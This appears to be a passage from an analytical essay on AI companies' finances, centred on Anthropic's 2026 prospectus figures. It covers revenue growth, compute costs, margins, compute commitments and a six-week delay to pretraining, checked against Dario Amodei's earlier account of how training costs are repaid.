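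OpenAI's research costs aren't fixed either. They rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. Lovely correctly replied to his readers that revenue was growing faster. It grew 3.5-fold, while research spending grew 2.5-fold. Gross profit covered 13% of research spending in 2024 and 29% in 2025, but the shortfall still doubled from $6.8 billion to $13.6 billion. OpenAI needs its revenue to keep growing faster than its research spending for several more years, and investors have to cover the shortfall in the meantime.

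*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, argues from prices that the leading AI developers make a large profit on each answer. Independent hosting companies charge $3.48 per million output tokens for the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, presumably without losing money, while the leading developers charge $12 to $25 for models that are only somewhat better. A commenter objects that frontier models are probably much bigger and cost far more to run, so only part of the price difference is profit.

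The post says OpenAI spent $25 billion in the first half of 2025, which is badly wrong. The company's costs for the whole year were $34 billion and were rising fast, and *OpenAI's First Half Results*, by Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, reported that it burned $2.5 billion in cash in those six months. The post's argument doesn't depend on the $25 billion figure.

The same commenter explains how growth turns good margins into losses. As in Amodei's toy numbers, a developer breaks even when the share of compute it uses for research equals its gross margin, say 50%. But if it will have three times as much compute next year, will use half of it to serve customers, and wants to use that same amount for research now, the research alone would take one and a half times all the compute it has today.

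The post acknowledges that models may not stay at the frontier long enough to repay their training, but treats this as a danger to individual companies. If no developer could afford to train the next generation, they would all keep selling the current one, and no newer model would make it obsolete. It is plausible that the technology would survive this way. But Patel's objection applies here too, because developers with no lead over their rivals may be unable to charge much more than inference costs. The investors who paid for the training might then never get their money back, even though people would still have AI to use.

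## What have Anthropic's accounts shown since the interview?

Anthropic published its accounts for the first time on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus that American companies file before selling shares to the public. The prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), covered results up to the end of June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq later that month, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

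American securities rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, which in Anthropic's case cover 2023 to 2025. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2026 figures are unaudited. Those figures include the company's first quarterly operating profit.

### The revenue Amodei cited

Amodei told Collison that revenue had gone from zero to $100 million in 2023 and to $1 billion in 2024. Recognised revenue was much lower, at $41 million and $386 million, according to a newsletter post on the filing (Parekh, 2026).

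Amodei was evidently using run-rate figures. InterCapital's investor page *Meet the father of Claude* gives annualised revenue of roughly $87 million in January 2024 and $1 billion at the end of that year. If sales grow at a steady percentage rate and end the year at ten times their starting level, revenue for the year is about 39% of the annualised figure for December. That would be $39 million for 2023 and $391 million for 2024, very close to what Anthropic reported. The $4 billion he mentioned for mid-2025 must also be a run-rate, since recognised revenue for that half-year was $1.16 billion.

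His claim about growth holds up on the stricter measure, recognised revenue, which rose 9.4-fold in 2024 and almost twelvefold in 2025, to $4.6 billion. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier.

Anthropic's accounting for sales through cloud marketplaces makes its revenue look larger. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that the company books these sales gross, counting the whole price the customer pays as revenue and the marketplace's cut as a cost. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Booking sales gross doesn't affect profit, but it lowers any cost that analysts express per dollar of revenue.

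### A profit without a pause in spending

Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The table combines figures from Rijo and from Sacra's company report *Anthropic* (2026), with the first quarter calculated by subtraction.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
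| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | $0.72 | $0.48 | $0.58 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. A larger first-quarter loss left it with an operating loss of $693 million for the half-year, compared with a loss of $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025.

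In Amodei's example, revenue grows no faster than training costs, so the developer makes losses until the growth stops. Anthropic instead made an operating profit in the second quarter while its compute costs were still growing fast. Its revenue was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, while its compute costs were only four times as high.

Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic attributes its second-quarter profit to revenue outgrowing the cost of capacity it had committed to in advance. Amodei described the same effect to Patel in February 2026, when he said that developers make a profit if they underestimate demand. Some of the second-quarter profit therefore came from a forecast that was too low, which a company can't count on repeating every quarter.

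Still, an operating profit is a harder test than the one Amodei set, because the company has to pay for its next models as well as its current ones. Second-quarter revenue exceeded that quarter's compute bill by $6 billion. The compute bill for the previous two quarters combined, including training and inference, was about $6.4 billion. Staff, marketing and payments to partners used up most of the $6 billion, so comparing the two figures doesn't give a payback period. But the models Anthropic sold that spring very probably earned back their training costs as a group, and quickly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 had recovered about 40% of its development cost when OpenAI replaced it.

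These results cover the whole company and don't show what any single Claude model cost or earned. A cheap, popular model could be offsetting losses from an expensive one that failed.

### What an 85% margin can mean

Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, presents an 85% margin as an answer to people who doubt the business. This is most likely a gross margin of the kind the Financial Times reported in September. It can't be the margin after all compute costs, because those took 48% of revenue even in Anthropic's best quarter. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, says the Financial Times put Anthropic's gross margin above 80%, before subtracting the cost of training models and the revenue it shares with partners such as Amazon.

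The compute line in the accounts doesn't settle the matter because it covers more than answering customers' requests, so Sacra warns against inferring a gross margin from it. If the reported 80% also applies to the second quarter, a rough split of the compute spending would be at most $2.3 billion for serving customers and at least $3.2 billion for training, experiments and perhaps free users.

A margin of 80% after inference costs would make Amodei's example much safer, because a model would have to bring in only 1.25 times its training cost to break even. But if the cloud partners kept a fifth (an invented figure) of the sales made through their marketplaces, the margin would fall to about 70%, and the model would have to bring in 1.4 times its training cost.

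Amodei asked Collison to assume that a model makes good money after inference costs. That assumption looks sound for Anthropic in 2026, but it was shakier at the time of the interview. Sevilla and colleagues cited a projected gross margin of around 40% for Anthropic, and at that margin a model whose revenue is twice its training cost loses money.

### The $80.7 billion loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Almost all of it came from the accounting for Anthropic's fundraising, not from its models. The company had issued convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. When its valuation rose, the shares it would owe the noteholders became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Nolan puts this charge at $72.4 billion.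 Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion to similar accounting for agreements to sell notes.

Anthropic prefers an adjusted measure that leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions, and by that measure it made $1.6 billion in the half-year. But share-based pay is a real cost to shareholders, and researchers who build models receive much of their pay that way, so the operating result is the better comparison with Amodei's example. Anthropic warned investors that "our losses will continue".

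### The third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, after 144% in the second. The example requires revenue to grow tenfold in a year, or 78% every quarter. Growth of 47% a quarter comes to a little under fivefold a year. That is extraordinary for a company of this size, but a developer whose training costs rose tenfold would be in financial trouble at that rate.

Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo quotes Anthropic as giving two main reasons. It rented $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, at a much higher price than long-term capacity, and it recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

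The expensive compute is more interesting, because Amodei didn't mention this possibility when he explained profits to Patel. The developer in his explanation met extra demand by taking compute away from research, whereas Anthropic rented more at short notice. Buying too little compute can therefore be costly too, at least for a developer that won't cut its research.

Mowshowitz blames the slower growth partly on the models. Users disliked several recent versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic also cut its prices. According to Sacra, the company estimates that this reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If Mowshowitz is right, a disappointing generation of models slows sales growth within months, much as critics of the drug-company comparison would expect.

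Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but the early signs are not encouraging. Sacra gives run-rate revenue of $65 billion in July and an estimated $80 billion at the end of October, an increase of about 23% over at least three months.

### $900 billion of compute

Anthropic's compute commitments make Amodei's question about an overshoot a practical one. In October, the press gave very different totals for these commitments, because the first version of the prospectus left the overall figure blank and journalists had to add up the contracts themselves. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave the lowest total. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts worth $630 billion, while Parekh and Mowshowitz arrived at about $800 billion.

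The first amendment gave the missing figure, $895.4 billion. It is higher partly because it includes short-term contracts, leases that have not yet begun and deals signed after September. A further amendment on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Anthropic doesn't necessarily owe all of the $630 billion that Tully counted if its customers disappear. Of that total, 70%, or about $441 billion, was non-cancellable. This includes minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic must pay these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The SpaceX contracts, by contrast, have a 90-day notice period.

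Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitments and, as Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, can leave at any time. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, while $70.7 billion of its own commitments fell due over the following twelve months. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, but the five largest brought in about a quarter of revenue, so losing one or two of them would hurt the business.

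If Anthropic overshot and its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, the commitments for the first twelve months would use up all of it. Other running costs, excluding share-based pay and donations, are about $18 billion a year, so Anthropic would be short by roughly $21 billion. It could easily afford that, with $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the proceeds of the share sale.

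Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. If revenue still did not grow, the combined shortfall by then would be around $240 billion, and Anthropic would run out of cash during 2030. This crude estimate spreads the payments evenly and assumes that Anthropic honours every contract, signs no new ones and raises no more money.

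Amodei's warning to Patel about bankruptcy concerned a breakthrough that arrives a year late. On these numbers, Anthropic could survive one year without any growth, but not four. To bring compute back to the third-quarter level of 58 cents per dollar of revenue, it would need about $200 billion a year in revenue from late 2027 onwards, three times as much as now. Reaching that would take about nine months at the third quarter's growth rate, or a year and a half or more at the slower autumn rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, similarly concludes that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for Anthropic to recoup its spending.

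In December 2025, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, Amodei warned that some rivals were taking too much risk on compute spending, though he wouldn't say which. It is no longer obvious that Anthropic is more careful. Parekh's comparison from late November 2026 lists compute commitments of $895 billion for Anthropic, against run-rate revenue of $81 billion, and $750 billion for OpenAI, against about $70 billion. Each company has committed roughly $11 for every dollar of annualised revenue, although the contract terms may differ a good deal and Anthropic has recently had better margins.

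Investors don't seem worried yet. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That makes it easier for the company to raise more money if revenue falls behind.

### Slowing down

The example assumes that a developer always trains the next model, and on time. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, a 2023 statement, Anthropic wrote that if advanced AI turned out to be practically impossible to make safe, it would sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous systems from being developed. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in 2025 that pausing AI development was not possible, since there is little point in sounding the alarm if nobody can pause.

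Amodei could reply that one company's pause wouldn't stop the others. Mowshowitz found that position in the prospectus and concluded that Anthropic would "pace the frontier" only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to speed up AI research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

A month later, Anthropic briefly slowed down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay will last at least six weeks, until January, to give the company time to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted it and that smaller-scale research would continue. The delay shows that a leading developer can put off its next model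 without waiting for competitors to agree, but not that the whole industry could pause or that Anthropic could stop for a year.

In the 2025 example, a delay would save money at first, because the successor's training bill is the developer's only cost. Anthropic would save much less today, because six weeks of its commitments for the coming year come to about $8 billion, and it has to pay most of that however it uses the computers. It can use the spare capacity to serve customers or to replace some of the compute it rents at short notice. The current models also sell for six more weeks before a successor arrives, which helps recover their cost if no rival overtakes them first. Amodei also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its filters against misuse, and a finished model can't start earning back its training cost until customers can use it.
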